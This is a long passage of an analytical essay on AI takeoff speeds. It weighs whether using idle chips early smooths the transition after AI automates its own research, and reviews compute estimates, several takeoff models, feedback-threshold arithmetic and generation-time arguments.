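| Developer | Chips in use, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
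|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Together these median estimates, from Epoch AI, come to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the chips running if the total was 16 million.

The stock has grown a lot since then. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the data centres Epoch AI was tracking in July 2026 had a capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. Growth from the end of 2025 at the recent yearly rate would give only about 35 million, so 44 million may be too high, perhaps because some of the data centres were still under construction. The counts in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are also imperfect, because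 they include chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, leave out smaller manufacturers, and do not subtract old chips that have gone out of service.

The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold over one year. Using this rate instead of 3.3 changes the three speeds in the illustration to about 52, 15 and 380 when λ is 1.4. The slower growth makes the jump from idle chips smaller but doesn't change the order of the three speeds.

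Raw computing power may understate how many AI researchers existing chips could run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew nearly twice as much as its computing power. Newer chips evidently run agents better than their rated speed suggests. If the trend continues, the reserve of capacity for running agents, which matters most after automation, will keep growing faster than the reserve for training.

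Leading developers are taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, two leading labs together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply each year while the world's triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the world more than doubled its spending on chips and data centres every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world GDP.

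These dates help show which of Riché's cases applies. If automation comes in the 2030s, the leading labs may already have most of the chips they could get, and in that case hurrying now would make little difference to the speed of takeoff. But automation could come sooner. Chan and colleagues note that if recent trends continue, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take people months, although they call such extrapolations tentative. In the projection, the two labs would together have about 40% of the world's AI compute by then.

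A lab with half that share, a fifth of the world's chips, could increase its supply at most fivefold, by taking all the rest. That would make research 2.6 times as fast if λ is 0.6, and 9.5 times as fast if λ is 1.4. The real jump would probably be smaller, because other companies want those chips too. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI-generated text and code appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

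A lab could more easily take over the chips that serve its own customers. If it split its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, it could double its research compute within days by cutting the customers off. Research would then be between 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast over the same range of λ. Buying chips early would not remove this reserve, because labs need paying customers to afford the chips.

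## What do full takeoff models say when spending on chips changes?

Spending on chips, progress in algorithms and automation all affect one another, so an example that varies one and holds the others fixed can mislead. A few models simulate all three together. Their designers mostly wanted to forecast AI progress, not to test the smoothing argument, but each model has some part that a reserve of unused chips would affect.

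### Davidson's 2023 framework

Much of the later work builds on a model Tom Davidson made for Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. AI at the 20% level could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. He expects AI research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so AI would probably be doing much of that research when takeoff begins and all of it by the end.

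The length of takeoff depends on how far apart the two milestones are. Davidson's best guess is that the upper one requires 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as the lower one, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's plain summary of the report, gives reasons for both ends of that range. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and making a language model three times larger, with data to match, takes about ten times the training compute. If chimpanzees could not do even 20% of human cognitive work, the gap might be only tenfold. But AI's unusual strengths, such as a huge memory and constant attention, may let it do many tasks long before it can do the rest. Machines may already have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks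 people did in 1700, using methods that came nowhere near automating everything.

How fast AI crosses the gap depends on three growth rates:

growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of computation per dollar + growth of spending on the largest training run

In the simplest version, people do all the research. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, while the leading developer uses up the hardware overhang by raising its share of the world's AI chips. Once it can no longer raise that share, growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year. The average is about 3.2-fold a year, so crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years.

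The full model adds obstacles to human investment that the simple version ignores, which lengthens takeoff to 12 years. Adding automation then shortens it to five. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy. Research speeds up, and a growing economy leaves more money for training. Davidson guesses that AI research will already have sped up by a factor of between about 1.3 (on conservative assumptions) and 1.8 (on more aggressive ones) when takeoff begins, and that the speed-up will increase after that.

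Davidson also ran the model many times with its uncertain inputs drawn at random. The median takeoff lasted about three years. Takeoff lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth. The median is shorter than the takeoff in the best-guess run partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. For example, if AGI needs only a hundred times more effective compute than today's largest training run, the gap between the milestones cannot be 10,000-fold.

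Unused chips matter most in the fastest runs. Takeoffs of under a year mostly happen when the gap is small and the leading developer starts with a small share of the world's chips. The developer can then cross most of the gap just by taking a larger share. These runs are good evidence for the smoothing argument, because a developer that was already using those chips could not cross the gap this way.

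Full takeoff models also complicate Shulman and Sandberg's view that early human-level AI brings a gentler transition. In Davidson's framework, if AGI is easy to build, it arrives while developers still use few of the available chips, so takeoff tends to be faster. With a median estimate of 10^36 arithmetic operations to train AGI using 2020 algorithms, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 25%. Lowering the estimate to 10^31 raised that chance to about 40%. The two accounts differ because Shulman and Sandberg pictured hardware accumulating while researchers struggled with software, whereas Davidson pictured developers steadily using more of the hardware.

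The easy case has become more likely since 2023. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's framework originally predicted AGI in 2040, but gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with inputs updated for the faster growth of compute and algorithms since then. Developers have also taken up more of the world's chips, so the shorter forecast does not by itself mean a larger reserve.

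The framework is less informative about what happens after full automation. Davidson thought superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year, because AGI would multiply software research more than tenfold. But he concentrated on the transition to AGI because he thought a fast takeoff was more likely to start there. The model also leaves out training data and the delays between building AI and using it. It assumes that capability improves continuously with research, so it cannot produce a jump from a single discovery. Davidson adjusted the final probabilities by eye to allow for some of these limitations.

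### Riché's runs with faster spending

In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, Maxime Riché checked a simpler model of three overhangs by raising spending in Davidson's model. Riché raised two settings together and kept them equal. They control how fast the share of world output spent on compute grows before and after investors recognize AI's potential. As the simpler model predicted, takeoff reached a higher peak speed, both with Davidson's best-guess inputs and with lower training requirements for AGI.

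Riché was right to draw only a tentative conclusion from this, because spending also grew faster during takeoff in these runs. That would speed up takeoff even if early spending had no effect. A cleaner test would raise spending before takeoff and then return it to its old path. The settings also control how much the world spends on buying compute, while Davidson measures the overhang by the share of existing chips that the largest training run uses. So the runs are closer to a test of building more chips than of using idle ones.

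In the simplest version of Davidson's framework, the answer depends heavily on what one measures. Suppose, for illustration, that AI does none of the research, the largest training run now uses 1% of the world's AI chips, and all other factors together raise effective compute 2.5-fold a year. The developer either doubles or quadruples its share of the chips every year until it has them all.

| Growth in effective compute before takeoff starts | Growth needed during takeoff | Length of takeoff if the share doubles each year | Length if the share quadruples each year |
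|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 8.2 years | 9.5 years |
| 1,000-fold | Tenfold | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| Tenfold | 10,000-fold | 6.1 years | 6.5 years |
| Tenfold | Tenfold | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |

In the top row, both developers run out of extra chips before takeoff ends, and both finish 12.5 years from now. The faster spender starts takeoff 16 months earlier, so its takeoff lasts 16 months longer. This is the strongest case for the smoothing argument, because people get more time with strong AI and takeoff ends no sooner. In the bottom row, takeoff comes so soon and is so short that neither developer runs out of extra chips, so the faster spender has a shorter takeoff.

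The faster spender's takeoff would look more dangerous in every row on Riché's measure, peak speed, because its effective compute is growing tenfold a year when takeoff begins, compared with fivefold for the slower spender. But its takeoff lasts longer in three of the four rows. Automation would weaken this advantage, because the faster spender would also get help from AI earlier, so its takeoff would end sooner.

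### When chips and the economy join the loop

Software-only simulations hold the stock of chips fixed, and Davidson's 2023 framework gives numbers but no simple rule for when growth takes off. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides such a rule. In its model, progress in each of several research sectors makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software helps people design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

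A stripped-down version shows how the loops combine. Let the AI workforce be software efficiency times chip quality times the number of chips, and let every sector draw on that workforce. Suppose each doubling of the workforce eventually brings

- r_S doublings of software efficiency, where r_S is the returns to research effort in software;
- a × r_H doublings of chip quality, where r_H is the returns in chip research and a is the share of that research that AI has automated;
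- e doublings of the number of chips, because a richer economy buys more.

The workforce is the product of the three quantities, so their doublings add up. Growth keeps speeding up if one doubling of the workforce leads to more than one further doubling:

r_S + a × r_H + e > 1

With software alone, this is the familiar condition that r exceeds 1. The next table uses invented values of 0.8 for r_S and 3 for r_H.

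| What AI has automated | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 0.80 | Slows down |
| Software research and 5% of chip research | 0.95 | Slows down |
| The same, plus enough of the economy to make e = 0.1 | 1.05 | Speeds up |
| Software research and half of chip research, with e = 0.1 | 2.40 | Speeds up strongly |

Loops that would each fade on their own can therefore sustain one another. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth still reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output, within six years. A real economy would depart from the equations before then, but the result means it matters much less whether r for software is slightly above or below 1. The result still holds when there are tasks AI cannot yet do, as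 long as automation advances fast enough. This resembles Tadepalli's condition that the share of work needing people must keep shrinking.

As in the software-only equation, the initial number of chips affects how fast growth is but not whether it becomes explosive. A reserve may still greatly affect the timing when the software loop is too weak to make growth explosive without new hardware, because progress must then wait for factories, and a developer with a reserve can skip some of the wait. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a tenfold reserve equals about 29 months of growth in the world's AI computing capacity, which is a large part of a six-year path.

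Spending the overhang early would remove this shortcut, but AI could still improve chip design, and later the factories, which would add new computing power during takeoff. An early takeoff would start with a smaller stock of chips, but this disadvantage would then be temporary, as in the earlier example of two worlds with the same chips, and automated chip production could shorten it.

Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, uses the same difference to separate fast and slow views of takeoff. On the fast view, a software loop produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology barely changes. On the slow view, the loop becomes self-accelerating only once AI has also automated the physical work behind AI, such as making its hardware, so people see the physical world change first. Even then, the world goes from automated science to unrecognisable within years. If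 the slow view is right, idle chips are more dangerous, because they are the one large supply of hardware a developer could use before those physical changes appear.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model, first published in December 2025, describes what happens inside a lab in more detail. It follows a leading developer through three stages. First, AI automates all of the developer's coding. Then it catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the third stage, human researchers are obsolete, and AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

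In the model, the developer's compute grows over time, and users can change the assumptions about it. The developer uses compute to train models and to run AI workers and experiments. In most of the simulations, most of the progress toward AGI comes from software, but experiments limit how fast software can improve. Once AI writes code very quickly, speeding up coding further helps less and less, because new code can't be tested until chips are available.

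Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can partly make up for a shortage of chips. The fastest takeoffs usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which capabilities double in less and less time through better taste, without more compute or better coding. This happens if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. This is another form of the condition r > 1, but it concerns how much a lab learns per experiment instead of how much compute it needs to train or run a model.

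In the simulations, takeoff ranges from one that lasts a few months to one that fizzles out and reaches superintelligence only after compute grows further. The case for using up spare chips early is clearest when takeoff fizzles, because a stalled developer with a reserve could restart at once. With a strong taste-only singularity, a reserve would make an already fast takeoff somewhat faster.

In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly. In the simulation, a new algorithm now helps produce a more capable AI only after the developer has trained a model with it. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. It also means spare chips can be used to shorten training runs. With ten times as many chips, a three-month run could in principle finish in nine days, although developers cannot divide the work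 perfectly among so many chips.

The new version can also estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development, so it comes closer than the other models to testing the smoothing argument directly. But cutting compute doesn't test the effect of spending the overhang, because a cut lets a reserve build up, as a pause does. A proper test would compare two simulations with the same world stock of chips, one in which the developer had used its full share for years and another in which it took that share only when automation arrived.

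One of the model's forecasters warned that the inputs account only roughly for a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. The inputs also dated from December 2025, and the forecaster had since come to expect more investment in AI infrastructure.

A larger omission is that AI in the model never automates chip research, chip production or the wider economy. The forecasters correct for this by judgement. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the 2025 version gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% after considering what the model leaves out, especially hardware and economic automation. The increase is much bigger over three years because factories take time to respond. The larger three-year increase fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that a hardware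 loop can sustain growth when growth from software alone would fade.

The 2026 forecasters made similar adjustments. One of them varied the maximum time allowed between automated coding and AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Each simulation had an equal chance of a two-year, five-year, ten-year or unlimited maximum. In a quarter of the simulations, this forecaster also set a minimum of six months, because some research steps must happen one after another. These limits might affect takeoff in the same way as a fuller treatment of hardware and delays, but they can't be used to estimate how the result would change with a larger or smaller reserve of chips.

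### Simpler models driven by compute growth

The AI Futures Project's model had 33 parameters, and small disagreements about some of them have large effects. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model because a single parameter, which describes whether AI's ability to handle longer tasks grows faster than exponentially, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The 2026 version of the AI Futures model reduces this problem by relying mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs for a simplified forecast were a twofold speed-up now, a doubling of the gain (the speed-up minus one) every five months, and full automation of coding at a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then double a little over four times, which takes about 21 months and puts full automation of coding in the spring of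 2028.

METR's alternative model has eight parameters, which makes it easier to check. In this model, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032 if compute keeps growing at its current rate. The later date gives labs more time to use up the chips they could take from others. Models with different automation dates will therefore give different estimates of how many of these chips are left when automation arrives, even if their assumptions about chips are identical.

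*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties progress even more closely to chips. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks AI can complete. In its model, algorithms improve only as fast as growth in compute for experiments allows, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

The growth equation gives the same result if experiments are the only input to research. Algorithmic efficiency then eventually grows r times as fast as compute, so effective compute grows (1 + r) times as fast as compute, and halving the growth rate of compute halves that of effective compute. This no longer holds if AI research labour is also an input, because better algorithms enlarge the AI workforce even when compute is constant.

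The paper compares models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The time horizon rises with training compute in a similar way in both, as the theory predicts. But this comparison covers only training compute. It doesn't test whether researchers could keep finding better algorithms with a fixed supply of compute for experiments, which is the most important assumption for the period after automation.

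If the relation held after automation, a lab that released a tenfold reserve would get a large one-off rise in capability, then a burst of faster research, and then return to the pace set by chip production. Spending the reserve earlier would remove the jump without changing the final growth rate. The AI Futures Project's model can behave like this when its software loop dies out, but very differently when research taste improves fast enough to sustain the loop.

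No published result from these models isolates how an unused reserve affects the period after automation. The table separates what the models' designers tested from what each model's structure implies.

| Model | What can vary | Would a reserve of unused chips at automation change the later path? | Tested or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2023 framework | Total spending on chips and the share in the largest training run | Yes on the way to full automation, above all in takeoffs of under a year; little detail afterwards | Random runs show the effect before full automation; implied afterwards |
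| Riché's runs of that framework, in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* | Growth of spending on compute | Unclear, because spending also grew faster during takeoff | Riché tested faster spending, but not a separate reserve |
| Davidson and colleagues | Share of research automated in each sector; output pays for further research | It would change the timing, but not whether growth becomes explosive | Implied |
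| AI Futures Project, 2026 version | Compute available to the leading developer | Yes, most of all if a shortage of experiments has stalled the software loop | Implied; the model can simulate cuts in compute |
| METR | Growth of compute | Probably, since more compute would speed research up | Implied |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Growth of compute | Yes, through a one-off rise, after which chip production sets the pace again | Implied |

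## Does smooth progress before automation predict smooth progress after it?

AI has improved fairly steadily for more than a decade, but for nearly all of that time people did the research and labs had more chips every year. Once AI does the research, software may improve for months on a nearly fixed stock of chips. The past record is a good guide to progress after automation only if whatever made progress smooth still applies under those conditions. If progress does look the same after automation, a smooth takeoff requires only that labs keep using chips as factories deliver them.

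### The case for continuity

Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* makes the best-known argument for continuity. Christiano expects somebody to build a slightly weaker AI before anybody builds an extremely powerful one, and he expects the weaker one to be transforming the economy already. He therefore predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so people would have clear warning.

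The argument rests on incentives. If a developer can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could probably have made enormous profits six months earlier by training a weaker one for half the price. Christiano reasons similarly about self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so AI's contribution to research should overtake humans' when AI is about as fast as they are, not when it is already a thousand times faster.

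Suppose human researchers contribute 1 unit of progress a year, while AI contributes 0.01 units a year now and doubles its contribution every six months. After two years, the total has risen only from 1.01 to 1.16 units a year. After four years it is 3.56, and after six it is about 42. The pace never jumps from one month to the next, but it hardly changes for two years and then rises 36-fold over the next four. Christiano expects a fairly rapid change of slope around the crossover, so his argument supports a smooth rise in capability but not a steady growth rate.

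It also assumes that labs use AI in their research as soon as it helps. Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to do this, or can't, and then one day start. Unused automation would also be an overhang, and it could build up even in a lab that was using all its chips.

Another reason to expect continuity is that automation arrives one task at a time. The economists Jones and Tonetti modelled an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas, and fitted the model to historical data. In the model, growth accelerates very slowly because the tasks people still do hold it back.

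That constraint can disappear quickly near the end of automation. Suppose research consists of many tasks, all necessary, and AI does its share 100 times as fast as people would.

| Share of tasks AI does | Speed of research relative to people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 95% | 17 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

Automating the first 90% of tasks makes research nine times as fast, and automating the last 10% makes it another 11 times as fast. Christiano replies that people won't be a hard bottleneck by then, because they will be improving a process's output only a little by the time labs remove them from it. This is plausible if AI can do a passable job of every task before it takes over the last ones, but less plausible if a few tasks, such as choosing research directions, can't be automated until late.

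In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the work humans still do to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He argues that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Extra agents also bring diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people can direct 30 or 40, and hardly anybody could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

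These limits apply most clearly to labs where people still direct the work. Lambert thinks AI will soon run into them too, partly because similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. That could slow automated research, but the earlier growth rate still would not reliably predict the later one. Lambert's writing shows how quickly the evidence can change. In April 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued that measured capabilities were improving but not accelerating, and that labs raise benchmark scores quickly by training for the tests. Eleven months later, Lambert wrote that superhuman coding assistants were overturning many earlier claims about what building AI involves, though he still did not expect a fast takeoff.

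### A threshold inside a smooth curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the debate, objects that feedback loops can turn a tiny change into a huge one. In a nuclear reactor, each fission sets off others. If each fission causes 0.999 more on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds, but at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar threshold for AI research. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The total elasticity of algorithmic progress is the percentage by which the speed of discovery rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, with the number of people and chips held fixed:

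total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on discovery)

The direct effect is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make new ones much harder. The product in brackets represents the loop through AI itself, so that loop is weak if either part is weak.

Progress fades if the total elasticity is below 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and accelerates without any extra people or chips if it is above 1. In the earlier growth equation, the total elasticity is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r > 1.

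Suppose a 1% gain in algorithms directly speeds up discovery by 0.3% and also raises AI capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The total effect is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is below 1, so progress fades. If AI later does more of the research and the 0.5% rises to 1%, the total becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates. Such a change is likely. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

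The next table shows how the crossing could look. The total elasticity is 0.7 after the first doubling of efficiency and rises by 0.1 with each further doubling. The numbers of people and chips stay fixed. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − total elasticity) times as long as the one before, where the total elasticity is its value at the end of the previous doubling.

| Doubling | Total elasticity when it ends | Length in months | Months since start |
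|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3rd | 0.9 | 8.5 | 21.9 |
| 5th | 1.1 | 9.1 | 40.1 |
| 7th | 1.3 | 7.4 | 55.9 |
| 9th | 1.5 | 4.5 | 66.5 |
| 11th | 1.7 | 2.1 | 71.8 |

For the first 40 months, each doubling of efficiency takes at least as long as the one before it. Less than three years later, efficiency doubles about every two months. The curve has no break at the crossing, where progress is briefly exponential. Someone extending that exponential would expect efficiency to keep doubling every nine months.

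A careful observer would have some warning, because the doublings lengthen by 23%, then 15%, then 7%, then not at all. In practice, labs also hire people and buy chips, which can hide the early slowdown. Progress can then look steady while the feedback behind it grows stronger.

### What a steady growth rate measures

Past growth can reveal only part of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues break the condition into three factors that must multiply to more than 1:

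- the returns to research effort, r;
- the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable;
- the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms improve by 1%.

Estimates from historical growth rates are about the first factor. We can learn little from them about the second, which must have been small while people did nearly all the research.

Even the estimate of r is reliable only while research effort and algorithms both grow at steady rates, which economists call a balanced growth path. The growth equation implies that

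proportional change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of effort − β × growth rate of A

When the growth rate of A is constant, the left side is zero, so the earlier method works and r is the growth rate of A divided by that of effort. If effort suddenly starts to grow faster, the growth rate of A takes time to catch up, and until it does, the same division gives the wrong value for r.

For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. For years, research effort doubles once a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.2 times a year, so the method gives the right answer. Then AI starts doing some of the research, and effort begins to double three times a year.

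| Time since effort sped up | Doublings of efficiency per year | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| Just after | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 0.76 |
| 2 years | 3.1 | 1.03 |
| 3 years | 3.4 | 1.15 |

The true value is 1.2 throughout. For almost two years, the estimate would wrongly suggest that software research could not sustain its own acceleration. If growth in effort slowed instead, the estimate would be too high. For example, it would start at 2.4 if chip shortages cut that growth to half a doubling a year.

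Research effort may already have stopped growing steadily. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But they assume balanced growth in their rough calibration, which puts the feedback below the threshold for now.

### Spurts and stalls

A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Like the growth spurts discussed earlier, the loop can stall when a part that AI cannot improve becomes the bottleneck, or when the part that AI can improve reaches a ceiling.

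The slowdown can start early. In the earlier example of a model that runs in two steps using equal resources, the first time AI doubles the efficiency of the step it can improve, overall efficiency rises by 33%. The next three doublings raise it by 20%, 11% and 6%. Overall progress may therefore slow even while AI improves that step faster than ever.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results cheaply, such as in making models cheaper to run. It may help less with new architectures, which cost a lot to test. If so, progress after automation could come in spurts, each ending when the work reaches a component that AI cannot yet improve. Human researchers have probably avoided some of this unevenness by moving to whatever was holding progress back. Automated researchers could do the same only if they were good at every part of the work.

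### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop needs AI to be good at finding better algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow capability. Broad capabilities are the ones that raise economic output. They can fall behind the narrow one if better algorithms help less and less with broad tasks, for example because those tasks lack good training data.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if the total elasticity plus a second term exceeds 1. This term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, measures how the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, so algorithms accelerate. If every 1% gain in algorithms also weakens their effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the sum is 0.9, and growth in broad capabilities slows even as algorithmic progress speeds up.

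In that case, Christiano's measure, world output, could grow steadily while progress inside a lab accelerated rapidly. Output growth might then speed up abruptly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system working on benchmarks could discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. Narrow progress would then quickly become broad, and people outside the lab would see a jump even if the research behind it had accelerated smoothly.

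### Why generation time matters

The equations so far treat feedback as continuous, as if each improvement immediately produced a better researcher. In practice, AI researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time". When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, feedback raises the volume in steps of about a tenth of a second, whereas in AI research each step can take months or years.

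Generation time determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability passes every finite level. Suppose each generation takes six months and increases capability by the square of its current level. The table compares this stepwise growth with a continuous version of the same rule.

| Month | Continuous feedback | Six-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
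| 6 | Infinite | 2 |
| 12 | – | 6 |
| 18 | – | 42 |
| 24 | – | 1,806 |
| 30 | – | 3.3 million |

With fixed generations, capability never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps always gives a finite result. Growth is still much faster than exponential. The first step doubles capability, the fourth multiplies it by 43, and the fifth by about 1,800.

Capability can reach an asymptote only if generations shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord describes a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. If they instead took 2 years, 1 year, 2/3 of a year, 1/2 a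 year and so on, each would still be shorter than the last, but the total time would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote.

Ord proves that capability can reach an asymptote only if generations shorten fast enough, however large the gain per generation. Shortening that fast is also almost enough by itself, since capability would then reach an asymptote even if each generation added the same fixed amount.

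Generation times probably have a minimum. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it soon runs out of useful changes unless the model itself improves. An improvement to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months to appear in a new model. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

Ord therefore thinks an explosion might have several phases. Progress would start at the exponential rate set by human research, then speed up as automation shortens the generations. Once they cannot get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, and it would finally level off as capability approaches a limit. If each generation doubles capability and the generation time falls from a year to a month, growth rises from twofold a year to about 4,000-fold a year. Growth would then be steady again, but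 no one could have predicted the new rate from the earlier record.

### Training runs and the size of each step

A three-month training run hardly interrupts progress today. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, it rises 1.6-fold during the run. If research becomes ten times as fast, it rises about 100-fold during the run. A lab that trained models back to back in three-month runs would then see algorithmic efficiency jump about 100-fold from each model to the next.

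Labs would have good reason to shorten their training runs. At the faster pace, a one-month run would end with about seven times the effective compute of a three-month run that ends on the same day. It would use a third of the compute, but it would start two months later, with algorithms more than 20 times as efficient. The best length for a run is the time algorithms take to improve about 2.7-fold, which is six and a half months at the original pace and about 20 days at the faster one. If labs could always adjust their runs like this, each new model would still bring a 2.7-fold algorithmic gain, but much sooner.

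Progress comes in large steps when training runs cannot be shortened enough. If designing, training and testing a model took at least two months, each new model's algorithms would be about 20 times as efficient as the last model's. Fine-tuning and better software around the model could bring some improvement between new models. A rule requiring longer testing would make the steps larger, unless it also slowed research during the testing.

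A lab could use spare chips to finish each training run sooner, which would bring smaller steps in capability more often, or to train a bigger model in the same time, which would bring larger steps. Spending the overhang before automation removes the jump that would come from training a bigger model on spare chips, but it also leaves the lab with fewer spare chips for shortening its runs.

Small steps matter because, as Ord warns, larger jumps between releases take away society's chance to learn from the harm intermediate systems do. Defenders of early spending want to preserve that chance, but years of small steps before automation do not guarantee small steps afterwards.

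### Which kinds of smoothness carry over?

Gradual improvement in algorithms is the kind of smooth progress most likely to continue after automation. Automated researchers will start with the algorithms that people leave them, and they will still need time to find and test better ones. But a single invention as important as the Transformer could bring a large gain at once on chips that labs already have.

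Gradual improvement can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year even if progress were continuous, and about a 60% chance that it would last less than five years.

A steady growth rate is much less likely to carry over, because it depended on steady growth in people and chips. Years of smooth scaling are good evidence that progress can stay smooth while people do the research and the supply of chips keeps growing, but weak evidence about the months after AI takes over the research.

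Smoothness also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, when an AI's success rate rises from 99% to 99.99%, it gains less than one percentage point, but the average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 10,000. The length of time AI can work unsupervised can therefore increase greatly while its success rate barely changes.

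Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the feedback. It helps more to track how the strength of the feedback is changing, and how far and how quickly generation times can fall. Leading labs know their own generation times, and Ord suggests requiring them to report these, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

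## What do measurements of AI research show so far?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. The share is rising fast, but very unevenly across kinds of work. It is harder to tell whether this has sped up research as a whole, and harder still to tell whether research would have sped up without more chips.

### How much of the research AI does

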